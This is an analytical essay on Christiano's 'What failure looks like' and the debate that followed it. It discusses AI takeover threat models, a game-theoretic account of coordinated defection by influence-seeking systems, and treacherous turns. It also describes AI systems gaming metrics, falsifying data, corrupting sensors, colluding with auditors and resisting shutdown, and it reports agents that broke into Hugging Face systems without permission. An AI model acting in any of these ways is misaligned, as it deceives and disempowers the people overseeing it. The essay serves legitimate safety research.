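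The collapse in Part II mixes two kinds of failure. Some systems break because conditions are strange, as ordinary software might, and others stop cooperating because they expect to gain. The first kind could start a collapse without any influence-seeking. Christiano thought the immediate results might be hard to tell apart from an accident in any complex system, or from a conflict, since many people would probably sympathise with the AI systems. The main difference is that people can normally repair the damage after an accident, but in Part II they are left with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated for them to remove.

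### The bloodless version

Christiano also described how the same result could come about without an overt catastrophe. As police forces, government departments and armies become more automated, leaders can control them only through complicated systems. One day military leaders may issue an order and find it ignored. They might panic and respond forcefully, but the response could run into the same problem.

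Suppose a defence minister orders an automated air-defence unit to stand down, and it stays active. She tells a second unit to disconnect it, but software runs that one too. She can dismiss the officers nominally in charge, though none of them disobeyed her. She still has her office and her legal powers, but she probably lost control some time before she gave the order.

In this version, influence-seeking systems could gain control legally or by manipulating people, without an economic collapse or a war. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, where any violence would be mostly between humans. But the bloodless version takes longer, and Christiano allowed for it only if people avoid an overt catastrophe for that long.

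### How gradual growth can end abruptly

The collapse in Part II can happen quickly even if no system suddenly becomes much more capable. Steady growth in automation could carry society past the point where it can recover, with little visible change until a shock arrives.

AI systems might also wait to attempt a takeover until they can succeed. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) distinguished between a system's abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three may improve gradually. But if systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they won't try until they are likely to win. People would then see no failed attempts before the successful one.

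Another commenter in the same discussion asked why the systems wouldn't deceive people about smaller things in the meantime. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, which would be a warning shot well short of a takeover. The reply was that the executive would want to retaliate or shut the AI down, so a patient system would avoid such tricks. This seems right for a system with distant goals and good judgement, but a system that has near-term goals, or expects its developer to replace it next month, has less reason to wait. So smaller attempts seem likely unless nearly all influence-seeking systems are patient.

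### Why would the systems defect?

A correlated failure might never happen, even if people couldn't recover from one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He expected them to police each other and strengthen the safeguards against catastrophe. Similarly, the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

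Wei Dai wasn't sure how this step worked either, but suggested reasons a system might prefer a catastrophe. It may predict that people will otherwise organise and take back their lost influence. It may expect to seize human property in the confusion, or expect desperate people to hand over more power in return for help.

He also thought that many actors could defect together without especially strong agreements. In China's warlord era, for example, which began in 1916 as central authority broke down, many military commanders began ruling their own territories at around the same time. In his view, today's leaders don't launch coups because most of them, especially in rich democracies, could do nothing after a coup that would serve their values better than the power they already have.

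The warlords are a good example of how shared circumstances can lead many people to rebel without conspiring. Each commander could see that the government was weak, and that the others could see it too. But a commander with his own troops and a province to tax could do fairly well even if few others rebelled. The example is less helpful if an AI system can defect safely only when many others join it.

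Ngo replied that the outcome depended on whether enough systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Wei Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually become that powerful if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said probably, but he was quite uncertain, partly because he didn't know how many powerful systems would be mostly aligned or how willing the others would be to take risks. He mainly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way. Wei Dai had noted that systems which expect to end up with most of the universe anyway might have no reason to cause a catastrophe, and that their gaining control without one would be almost as bad for people in the long run.

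A hypothetical game shows how the two arguments fit together. Eight influence-seeking systems each hold 2 percent of all influence. If one defects alone, people shut it down and it gets nothing. If all eight defect, they have a 70 percent chance of succeeding and holding 5 percent each, and a 30 percent chance of getting nothing. Defecting together therefore gives each system an expected 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for staying loyal.

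Two outcomes are stable. If every system stays loyal, one that defects alone falls from 2 percent to nothing. If every system defects, one that backs out keeps 2 percent instead of an expected 3.5 percent. Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

A system expects to gain by defecting if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is more than 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 57 percent. If the other seven decide independently, each must be about 92 percent likely to defect, since the chance that all seven defect is then 0.923⁷, or about 0.57.

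Now suppose that a war weakens people's ability to respond, so that three defectors are enough. A system then needs only two of the other seven to join it, and defecting is worthwhile if each is about 26 percent likely to do so. The systems' goals and abilities haven't changed, and they haven't needed to communicate.

| Illustrative case | Value of staying loyal | Defectors needed | How likely each of the others must be to defect |
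|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 2% | 8 | 92% |
| After a shock | 2% | 3 | 26% |
| Normal times, but people are expected to take back half | 1% | 8 | 84% |
| Normal times, for a system that holds 4% | 4% | 8 | No likelihood is high enough |

Ngo's objection applies to the last case. A system that already holds 4 percent would stay loyal even if it were certain the others would defect, because it expects only 3.5 percent from joining them. It would also have a reason to warn people. The possibility that people will take back influence, which Wei Dai raised, makes loyalty worth less, but it changes the result much less than the shock does.

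The game supports the claim that a society which has been safe for years can become much less safe in a week, but it doesn't show that a collapse will happen. Even after the shock, a lone defector still gets nothing, so it remains stable for all the systems to stay loyal. The game also assumes that the systems care only about their average share of influence, and a more cautious system would need better odds to defect.

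When Ngo reread the essay in 2020, he lowered his credence in this scenario. He asked whether AI would need to control armies to make a shock irrecoverable, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. In the game, these questions correspond to how many defectors are needed and how likely they are to succeed. Christiano did not answer them in the essay, and without answers it is hard to say how close any real society is to the threshold.

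### Would many systems really fail together?

Niplav called Part II a "collective treacherous turn" and doubted that systems of very different intelligence could coordinate one. Each might have an incentive to move before the others, but early moves would alert people. The systems would also have to know very early that they wanted to turn on people. Niplav still thought Part II held up pretty well, partly because AI systems might cooperate by merging their goals.

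In December 2020, Hubinger argued that coordination might be easy because the systems would be similar. He expected training an advanced AI to cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing system, and competitors would imitate a method that had already worked. Nearly all advanced AI would then be about equally aligned or misaligned. Misaligned systems could wait and defect at the same time. In the game, copies that reason alike could each expect the other seven to make the same choice, so the 92 percent requirement would be easy to meet.

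One commenter objected that developers would adapt the same system to different tasks with different data, which could change how well aligned it was. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, adapting it mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying aims alone. But humans are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate, and even two identical systems can come into conflict if each seeks influence for itself.

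The market now offers far more models than Hubinger's argument might suggest, but they do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on another, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

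Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. They cite another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, that also found more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, buying AI from several companies will protect less against a shared failure than the number of suppliers suggests.

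Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models, and capable models may get only the most misleading questions wrong. The study also measures errors on exams, and two systems can misread the same question without sharing a goal. It is therefore much stronger evidence for the accidental part of the cascade, in which the same strange conditions break many systems, than for deliberate defection.

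The results also matter for automated immune systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company. An AI auditor could overlook a dangerous system in the same way, even without trying to protect it.

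METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated for days, without permission, to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that should have been isolated from one another pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. This is some direct evidence of coordination, and it weakens niplav's doubt, at least for agents from a single developer. It doesn't settle whether systems from rival companies, working for different owners, would cooperate as readily.

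### Do current systems seek influence?

Those agents were apparently not trying to gain lasting power. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says the agents wanted to find out how an evaluation was grading them. That is closer to the pursuit of scores in Part I than to behaving well for years to gain control. But the agents did get around human restrictions for the sake of a score, and a more capable system might find that influence also helps it score well.

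When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He thought recent incidents suggested that this was no longer just a theoretical possibility.

The incidents have also served as a warning shot. Cotra reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training afterwards to improve safety. But there may not be another warning shot before a failure that people cannot reverse.

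In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works at Anthropic, judged most existing models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. On this view, Part II is mainly a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

AI could also behave well nearly all the time and still be dangerous. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, put about 90 percent on the claim that current AI tries to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still thought that misaligned behaviour on the few remaining inputs could create a risk of more than 10 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the discussion, thought most of the risk came from systems that consistently have large unintended goals. Part II is mostly about such systems. But a war would give many systems unusual inputs at the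 same time, so rare misbehaviour could also be correlated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's own models. If it has, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

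In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Limited capabilities are little reassurance about Part II, in which AI systems are safe for as long as they are too weak to gain from defecting.

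Christiano's estimates of AI risk have risen. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These figures don't measure his confidence in the cascade he described in 2019. In September he was worried that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve extremely fast, perhaps making more algorithmic progress in six months than in the past decade, which is much closer to the fast takeoff he had set aside in 2019.

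## How did the first readers understand the two parts?

Christiano wrote little in his short essay about what finally happens to people, so readers imagined the ending themselves, often in ways he hadn't intended.

### Persuaders or armies?

In 2019 Dylan Matthews wrote about the essay for the news site Vox. He read Part I as describing human irrelevance, though not quite extinction, with people becoming agents of the machines they had created. In his account of Part II, society breaks down because the systems it relied on fail. The remaining machines are very good at persuading people, and some people keep taking their advice.

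The essay's wording makes this reading natural. Part I ends with people spreading through the stars, where their current values are one force among many. Part II describes destruction and an army that ignores an order, but no army attacks anyone. "Influence" is also an ordinary word for what lobbyists have. Matthews explained the word using the example of a start-up founder, who has to influence investors and engineers, and concluded that machine learning would produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people.

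Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers. He argued that by the time of the catastrophe, every effective army would consist of robots, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome even if they united. He also thought Matthews had mistaken the source of influence-seeking. In Shulman's view, it comes from selection, and systems that seek power can sometimes get it by fighting humans.

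Christiano agreed that the article had misunderstood this, and accepted that his choice of word was partly to blame. He still preferred "influence" because he thought "power" was more likely to start a debate about what power is. He also corrected the article's suggestion that influence-seeking is dangerous because it makes a system worse at its job. He said that Part II "really is more like Terminator", and that the danger is that influence-seeking systems will eventually be in conflict with people and may be much more capable than people are.

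But Christiano didn't want readers to picture a war between robots and a united humanity. He expected failure to come soon after it became possible, and thought there were easier ways to fail than by losing such a war. Readers who imagined one might also think unity and stability would solve the problem, when they would only delay it. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that readers need to know where events are heading as well as how they begin.

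Christiano then conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that a phrase like "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He stood by the scene in which military leaders find their order ignored. Shulman seems right about the writing, because someone who reads that scene as an administrative breakdown may not notice that the same army could now be used against them.

### What the cameras show

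Christiano said robot armies were not a short-term concern in Part I. He thought that if the only problem is specifying goals, people can probably build systems that really do avoid killing anyone. One simple way is to train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because by then the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. He thought people should worry about an AI killing everyone only if it had acquired its own goals in training, which is the problem in Part II.

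Shulman replied by citing Christiano's earlier writing, in which Christiano was quite confident that a world that looks appealing on a screen is not the same as a good world. Christiano had also described an AI that corrupts the sensors, perhaps with the help of an outside attacker. An AI that controls what the cameras show could kill people without lowering its score.

In reply, Christiano said the earlier passage described how an unaligned system would behave, and that he didn't consider this the most likely outcome. Most ways of corrupting a camera involve intermediate stages with some hint of tampering. A weaker AI could recognise these hints, and training could then penalise them. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

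This reflected a difference over which failures are typical. Christiano expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case, so he thought the most realistic failures were near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent the most obvious disasters. Someone who expects things to go badly will find total failures more realistic. Part I therefore partly describes a civilisation that almost succeeded, which helps explain why it looks so peaceful.

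### How long is a slow catastrophe?

Christiano had called Part I a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In his replies to Shulman, he said Part I was misleading about duration. It covers the last period in which people could have done something, and that period could seem brief to an onlooker. He expected a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things went wrong, mainly because of the singularity, a period of extraordinarily fast technological growth.

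He gave the example of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. If there is one in 2050, he wrote, it's not clear that anyone really cares what happened during 2048 and 2049. He thought the essay's worst sentence on this point was the last one in Part I, about spreading through the stars, presumably because it makes the gradual decline seem to last for ages.

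This is compatible with the slow takeoff Christiano expected. In a hypothetical example, world output doubles in the four years from the start of 2042, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Illustrative date | World output (start of 2042 = 1) | Time until it next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2042 | 1 | 4 years |
| Start of 2046 | 2 | 2 years |
| Start of 2048 | 4 | 1 year |
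| Start of 2049 | 8 | 6 months |
| Middle of 2049 | 16 | 3 months |
| October 2049 | 32 | 6 weeks |

Projected output becomes infinite at the start of 2050, so growth would have to slow down before then. The takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. If things go wrong at the start of 2048 and a takeover follows a year later, a reform that takes three years to pass has to begin by the start of 2046, two years before anything has gone wrong.

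"Slow" in Part I therefore means that there is no sudden break for everyone to notice, not that people have decades to respond. Christiano did say that people might avoid the most overt failures for a long *subjective* time, presumably because so much would happen in each calendar year. But courts and parliaments work at human speed, so this would help them little.

Christiano left the takeover out for several reasons. He thought it would be far too late to act by the time robot armies were killing everyone, so he concentrated on the period before that. He also thought that picturing killer robots leads people to underestimate the problem, because they look for an objective that stops an AI from killing and feel optimistic when they find one. Finally, he wanted to describe what would be reasonably accurate whatever he believed about the singularity.

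In 2021 Christiano called it an error to have left out the period after the singularity. He had skipped it because he thought the damage would already be irreversible by then, but readers who didn't expect explosive growth would naturally understand the story differently. One such reader replied that they hadn't realised he was making no claims about that period.

The same difficulty arose when others retold the story. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, Clarke summarised Part I as ending with people extinct or mostly disempowered, and Part II as most likely ending with extinction. Clarke had made these endings starker after a reader complained that the first version hid the scale of the disaster. The reader argued that once AI systems are taking the solar system apart, people will survive only if something intentionally keeps them alive.

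Clarke still expected Part I to be less deadly on average, because its systems pursue a distorted version of what people want and might leave them alone. For example, a system that maximises reported life satisfaction at least has some use for people who can report it. Clarke also faced the opposite complaint, that predicting extinction without an argument was alarmist. People can look after themselves unless AI systems exterminate them or cause massive disruption as a side effect. Anyone predicting extinction therefore also has to argue that the systems will seek resources on an enormous scale and will be able to take them.

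### Could people stay half in control?

Shulman doubted that the world could remain for long in the condition Part I describes, and called such intermediate scenarios unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and will largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. But if they have lost the power to reverse such harms, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

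He could imagine one exception, a close balance between several centres of power. AI systems might take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remained under human control. The AI-controlled and human-controlled states could then coexist.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, agreed that the world would end up at one extreme or the other but questioned how easily people could reach the good one. If somewhat-aligned systems work on alignment, they may aim at the wrong thing in that work too. This approach could work if people could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would be relatively easy and there would be little to fear in the first place.

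This is a good objection to the hopeful half of Shulman's argument, because Part I becomes dangerous when people can no longer check AI systems. People would have to start using AI to improve AI before then. In the table's example, they might have only a few years in which the systems are strong enough to help and still simple enough to check.

### Are the systems in Part I agents?

In July 2020 Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, cut the essay to about half its length and its comments to less than a tenth. He labeled Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action". In his version of Part I, people depend on systems they don't understand, and every available metric shows success. He introduced "entire agents" only in Part II, where AI systems act to take power instead of just trying to do their jobs very well.

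Several commenters rejected the label "enemy action". They thought it suggested people using AI as a weapon, whereas Christiano was worried that developers would train dangerous systems by accident. One pointed out that such an AI need not hate anyone, since people may just be in its way, and preferred Christiano's term, "influence-seeking". Pace replied that agency was a core part of Part II, as Christiano's examples showed. He said people would work with such agents, and perhaps talk to them, until the agents defected. He also conceded that the label was very confusing and said he would edit it, but the summary still has it.

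Pace's contrast also implies that Part I involves no agents, and many readers understood it that way. The essay's order encourages this reading, because Christiano mentions systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals only after Part I. Donald Hobson's hopeful comment about patching rested on a similar assumption. He imagined AI that keeps to a preset range of actions, so a system that controls one city's traffic lights would never hack into another city's.

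Richard Ngo wrote a long criticism based on this reading in January 2021. He took Part I to be about the harm that could be done by AI that is narrow (competent only at particular kinds of task) and non-agentic (it doesn't plan and act in pursuit of goals), and he doubted that such AI could do so much harm.

A corporate AI that practises extortion, for instance, has to learn which kinds will lead to an arrest months later, and Ngo couldn't see how anyone would train it on that. A police AI that hides its failures has to stop surveys and studies from exposing them, even when people notice and object. He thought this would take reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a human's. But people can follow vague instructions because their intelligence is general, so such an AI should also be easier to train towards a vague goal like preventing crime. It might learn the wrong goal and resist correction,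 but then Part I would be the standard worry about misaligned agents and not a separate risk.

He also doubted that competition would force institutions to give AI so much power. Voters pay little attention to legislation, the biggest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, and governments regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller harms. Christiano disagreed about competition but didn't consider it central. He argued that easily measured goals would become easier to pursue, so organisations that pursued them would do better even if competition was no stronger than before.

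Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish the two parts by agency. The systems in Part I also understand the world in detail. It is their developers who proceed by trial and error, because they don't understand how the systems work. A system chosen this way could plan very intelligently to reduce the number of crime reports.

This answered the objection that Part I's systems would be too limited, but left open Ngo's question about what goals they would have. Developers can't easily train an AI on thousands of projects that each last ten years, so they will train it on shorter tasks and rely on what it learns there carrying over to longer ones. Ngo thought the AI would most naturally learn to follow instructions, because it receives them from the start of training, when it may have no concept of a rating and isn't good at fooling anyone. Christiano thought it could equally well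 learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. He believed that models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them.

Ngo also distinguished the easy measurements that developers use in training from the more demanding ones people can make once a system is in use. In the policing example, a city might train its AI on crime reports and then have criminologists study the results for years. Ngo argued that the AI would not have learned to game these studies because it never trained on them.

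Christiano expected a smaller gap, since developers would look for training methods that also did well on the expensive measurements. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If training worked for tasks lasting from one second to one month, it would have covered six orders of magnitude in duration, and extending it to two years would add only about one more.

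Ngo's distinction gives less protection against the systems Christiano had in mind, which could work out what criminologists look for. Ngo accepted that a misaligned system might deceive people on purpose, but he found it hard to picture one doing so without also deciding to take over the world directly. If he is right, the more capable the systems in Part I are, the harder it is to keep them out of Part II.

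By the end Ngo was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument. He added a note saying he no longer fully endorsed his criticism, and removed the criticism from a second copy of the essay. They still disagreed about how goals learned in training would carry over, which both now saw as a central question. Christiano estimated that if people really tried, the chance of a good result was at least 25 or 50 percent and at most 50 or 75 percent.

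A commenter on Pace's summary later passed on the correction that the systems in Part I are no narrower or less agentic than those in Part II, and admitted to having made the same mistake as Ngo. On this reading, the parts differ in what the systems learn to pursue, which is high scores in Part I and influence in Part II. Clarke's version of the story starts with many agentic AI systems and then divides into the two parts.

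The correction makes Part I more dangerous, since its systems can plan around the people who try to restrain them. It also makes Part I less distinctive. The same commenter concluded that both parts were versions of the classic worry that AI systems will take control of humanity's future, much as humans took control of the gorillas'.

### Is Part II just the treacherous turn?

Christiano offered his essay as an alternative to a stereotype, but some readers thought Part II was close to that stereotype. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, avturchin wrote that most earlier catastrophe stories were "hyper-rational", with an AI deciding from first principles to make infinitely many paperclips. He thought real machine-learning systems fail either at random or slowly, by overoptimising some measure of performance.

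Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this a straw man of the older stories. In Bostrom's story, the AI prepares covertly, makes its treacherous turn and then takes over. Kokotajlo matched these stages to Part II, in which systems gain influence by gaming tests, come to care more about what they will control after a catastrophe, and finally leave leaders with no one who obeys them. Davis saw the same turn happening piecemeal across society.

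Davis also traced Part I to a 2013 essay in which Christiano asked why the future might be good. In both, the whole economy takes off, and the question is how humane it remains before it becomes competent enough to lock in its values. Davis summarized Christiano's answer as "Mostly" in 2013 and "Not" in Part I.

The comparison with Bostrom captures the most important feature of Part II: the systems behave well only while doing so benefits them. But it leaves out much of what makes Part II a story about society. Bostrom's AI has to judge its own strength, whereas each system in Part II also depends on what the other systems do and how badly people need them all. Some failures in the cascade are accidental rather than treacherous, and the cascade need not leave a single AI in charge.

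Secrecy also matters less in Part II than in Bostrom's story. A treacherous turn works because the overseers don't see it coming, whereas in Part II people may broadly understand the danger and still do too little about it. If there were only one deceptive system in Bostrom's story, exposing it would prevent the turn, but people in Part II could expose several and go on depending on the rest.

The comparison can also lead readers to overlook a possible defence. Christiano wrote that it was hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a collapse without a large, explicit effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines. A city that can run its water supply by hand is better protected against the failures in Part II, but that ability would help much less against a single superintelligence able to attack the city directly.

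## Are the two parts stages of one story or separate scenarios?

Whether preparing for one part helps with the other depends on how the two parts are related. For example, a city that can run its water supply by hand has prepared for the collapse in Part II, but it may still be relying on false crime figures, a problem from Part I. Readers have understood the relation between the parts in four ways.

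On one reading, the two parts are successive stages. People first lose some control over systems they can't understand, as in Part I, and then lose the rest in the sudden collapse of Part II. Carl Shulman came close to this view when he argued that a half-controlled world would be unstable.

Others treat the parts as alternative endings. Ben Pace's summary suggests this by giving them separate labels, and Sam Clarke said it more directly in an October 2021 summary. In Clarke's version, both parts start from the same world, where many AI systems gradually become more capable and take over important work such as policing and manufacturing, and most people grow much richer. Things then go badly in "one of two ways", depending on whether the systems have learned to pursue the proxies they were trained on or some unrelated objective.

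Clarke added in brackets that a combination was more likely, which is closer to the reading that the two parts are simultaneous processes that make each other worse. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has published a mathematical model that combines them in this way.

The parts may also be two descriptions of one problem, in which AI systems acquire goals that people didn't intend and people can't take back control. One commenter saw them this way, comparing both parts to humans taking control of the gorillas' future.

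Christiano has made remarks that support each of these readings, partly because his own telling of the story changed between 2019 and 2023.

### What the 2019 wording supports

Early in *What failure looks like*, Christiano said he would tell "the story" in two parts, which suggests that the second part continues the first. In Part II, he wrote that influence-seeking systems, once entrenched, can cause a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one in which people lose control completely. He also noted that while these systems are still making themselves useful, the world still has all the problems of Part I.

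But the transition can happen only if influence-seeking systems appear and become entrenched, and Christiano didn't know how often training would produce them. The wording therefore supports reading Part II as coming after Part I and growing out of its world, but it doesn't imply that Part I always leads to Part II.

One reason to read the two parts as separate scenarios is that they have different causes. Part I happens because some goals are easier to measure than others, and Part II happens because systems that seek influence tend to gain it. Christiano also gave them different outcomes, a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in Part I and "sudden breakdowns" in Part II, and different ways of "going out". Finally, Part I continues until people spread through the stars, with their present values as one weak force among many. A collapse that left people with no control would have ended that story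 earlier. But Christiano later weakened this last point by singling out the sentence about the stars as the essay's most misleading one on how long Part I lasts.

Christiano was most explicit about how the parts relate after introducing them, when he called them "problems" and said that in practice they would interact with each other and with the instability that rapid progress causes. He didn't explain how, but the rest of the essay suggests an answer. To catch an influence-seeking system, people have to understand the situation better than it does, and in Part I they are losing that understanding. Influence-seeking could in turn make Part I worse, because when people hand the patching of broken proxies to AI, some of those systems may have reasons to leave gaps.

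Christiano's remark that no clean line separates a broken proxy from a system that isn't pursuing the proxy supports the reading that both parts describe one problem. Onlookers couldn't tell from its behaviour why the law-enforcement system seizes resources and resists being decommissioned. It might be protecting its crime figures, which it can't keep low once someone has switched it off, or it might be seizing the resources for another purpose.

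The two things are still different, even though the boundary between them is blurred. A system whose only goal is low crime figures could in principle accept a replacement that kept the figures just as low, while a system whose goal is its own influence could not.

The essay as a whole best fits the reading in which the two parts interact, with Part I usually coming first where both occur. It leaves open whether Part I can end suddenly on its own, a question Christiano took up two years later.

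### A version of Part I with a violent ending

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in April 2021, describes a world in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He thought the story might lie between the 10th and 20th percentiles on each of these counts, so he did not offer it as his main forecast.

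The failure in this story is "outer" because all the AI systems try to make things look good to human judges, who have AI to help them. This is a natural extension of what people trained the systems to do, and none of them has a hidden goal like those in Part II. The story therefore shows what Christiano thought could happen if Part I's problem became severe and Part II's never arose.

The story begins with an economic boom. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, chooses investments and designs military drones. People still understand what is happening, and they are making a lot of money. But soon they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, or what would happen in a war between billions of drones. They start to judge AI by its results, such as companies paying their shareholders, products selling well, and American cities staying safe in elaborate war games.

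Some of the results turn out false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting its communications so that everything appears fine.

These failures are easy to fix. People penalise an adviser if its investments later prove fraudulent, recalculate the factory's score from corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn that they must avoid suspicion the following year as well as produce a good early report. People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that if one were attacked, hundreds of others would record it.

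The fixes work for a long time. When drones begin to commit thefts, kidnappings and extortion that nobody can trace to a legal person, new regulations make the attacks traceable and the cities become safe again. Nobody really understands the regulations or the surveillance behind them, but people can see that they are safe. They could still shut the whole system down at this stage. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts that show this.

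Warnings gradually stop being useful. At first, AI watchdogs can explain why a change is dangerous, and people respond. Later, people can't distinguish real dangers from invented ones. Ordinary auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't work out what they are for.

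At the end, the systems for detecting problems fail while every reported measurement is perfect. Machines hack or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and people end up either dead or completely powerless.

This ending is as abrupt and violent as the one in Part II, but it doesn't need a war or natural disaster to set it off, and it involves no visible cascade of failures. A visible catastrophe would have shown up in the forecasts and the systems would have avoided it, so the only kind that can still happen is one they can keep out of the reports permanently.

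A reader asked why the AI systems all seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they weren't and would constantly compete, as the marketing systems of two burger chains might compete for customers. But many of them could benefit if people were deluded, so they would tend to bring that about, perhaps without any explicit agreement.

He also considered what would change if the systems had learned other goals.

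| What the AI learned to want | What it would have to control |
|---|---|
| Reports that look good to people | All the sensors and records people could check |
| A low training loss for a copy of itself | The computers that hold and train that copy |
| Something unrelated, such as paperclips | Enough to stop people taking back its resources |

Christiano thought all three goals would lead to fairly similar stories, though the systems in the lower two rows would usually fail people somewhat earlier, presumably because they have less to seize. Extra sensors would also do less to stop them. But he saw more technical ways to prevent those two goals from arising.

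The story also gives a clearer account of how the parts interact. Christiano called its failures "an important input into treachery" and argued in a reply that people will use many AI systems to predict and prevent treachery. He thought that if people understand those systems well enough to survive this story, they probably also understand enough to avoid a treacherous turn. He made an exception for a cascade of failures across the whole civilisation.

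The story is limited evidence about the real world. Christiano listed the assumption that every system extends its training objective in the natural way among its least realistic features. He also doubted that society would be so competent and united. He thought that in a less competent society, AI might commit fraud and theft everywhere until civilisation collapsed, long before anyone had built such an elaborate system of sensors. That would be another sudden ending with causes mostly from Part I.

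The story undermines the pairing of proxies with a whimper and influence-seeking with a bang. A system whose goal is good reports may end up seeking influence too, because taking control by force would stop people from correcting the reports.

### Two motives and one destination

In December 2021 Daniel Filan interviewed Christiano for the podcast AXRP and asked why AI systems might have bad motives. Christiano gave two related reasons, which roughly match the two parts.

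He illustrated one with an AI that manages a warehouse's deliveries. Its training depends on data about how well the deliveries went, and it may come to care about the data instead of the deliveries. Suppose it falsifies some delivery times, people find out, and they add the incident to its training as an example of bad behaviour. The AI might learn to concentrate on the deliveries. It might instead learn that the next time it falsifies the data, it must make sure nobody can ever record that it did. Both lessons are consistent with its training. If systems in many data centres learned the second lesson, they would share an interest in taking permanent control of the incoming data.

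In the other case, described in Part II, systems perform well because this serves an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, and later defect in a cascade. Christiano told Filan that this case was "more speculative and more brutally catastrophic", but he thought both cases led to basically the same place, by trajectories that look a little different.

This is a change of emphasis from the 2019 essay, where the two parts had different causes and visibly different endings. Here the causes still differ, but the endings are nearly the same.

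The interview also suggests that how the failure ends depends on people as well as machines. By default, Christiano pictured the world gradually slipping out of human control. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out whom to hold responsible. He expected this gradual outcome mainly because, in the cases where things go wrong, he thought people wouldn't push back very hard. If they did become unhappy enough to try to switch the machines off, a violent conflict might follow. By then AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered, and he expected people to lose.

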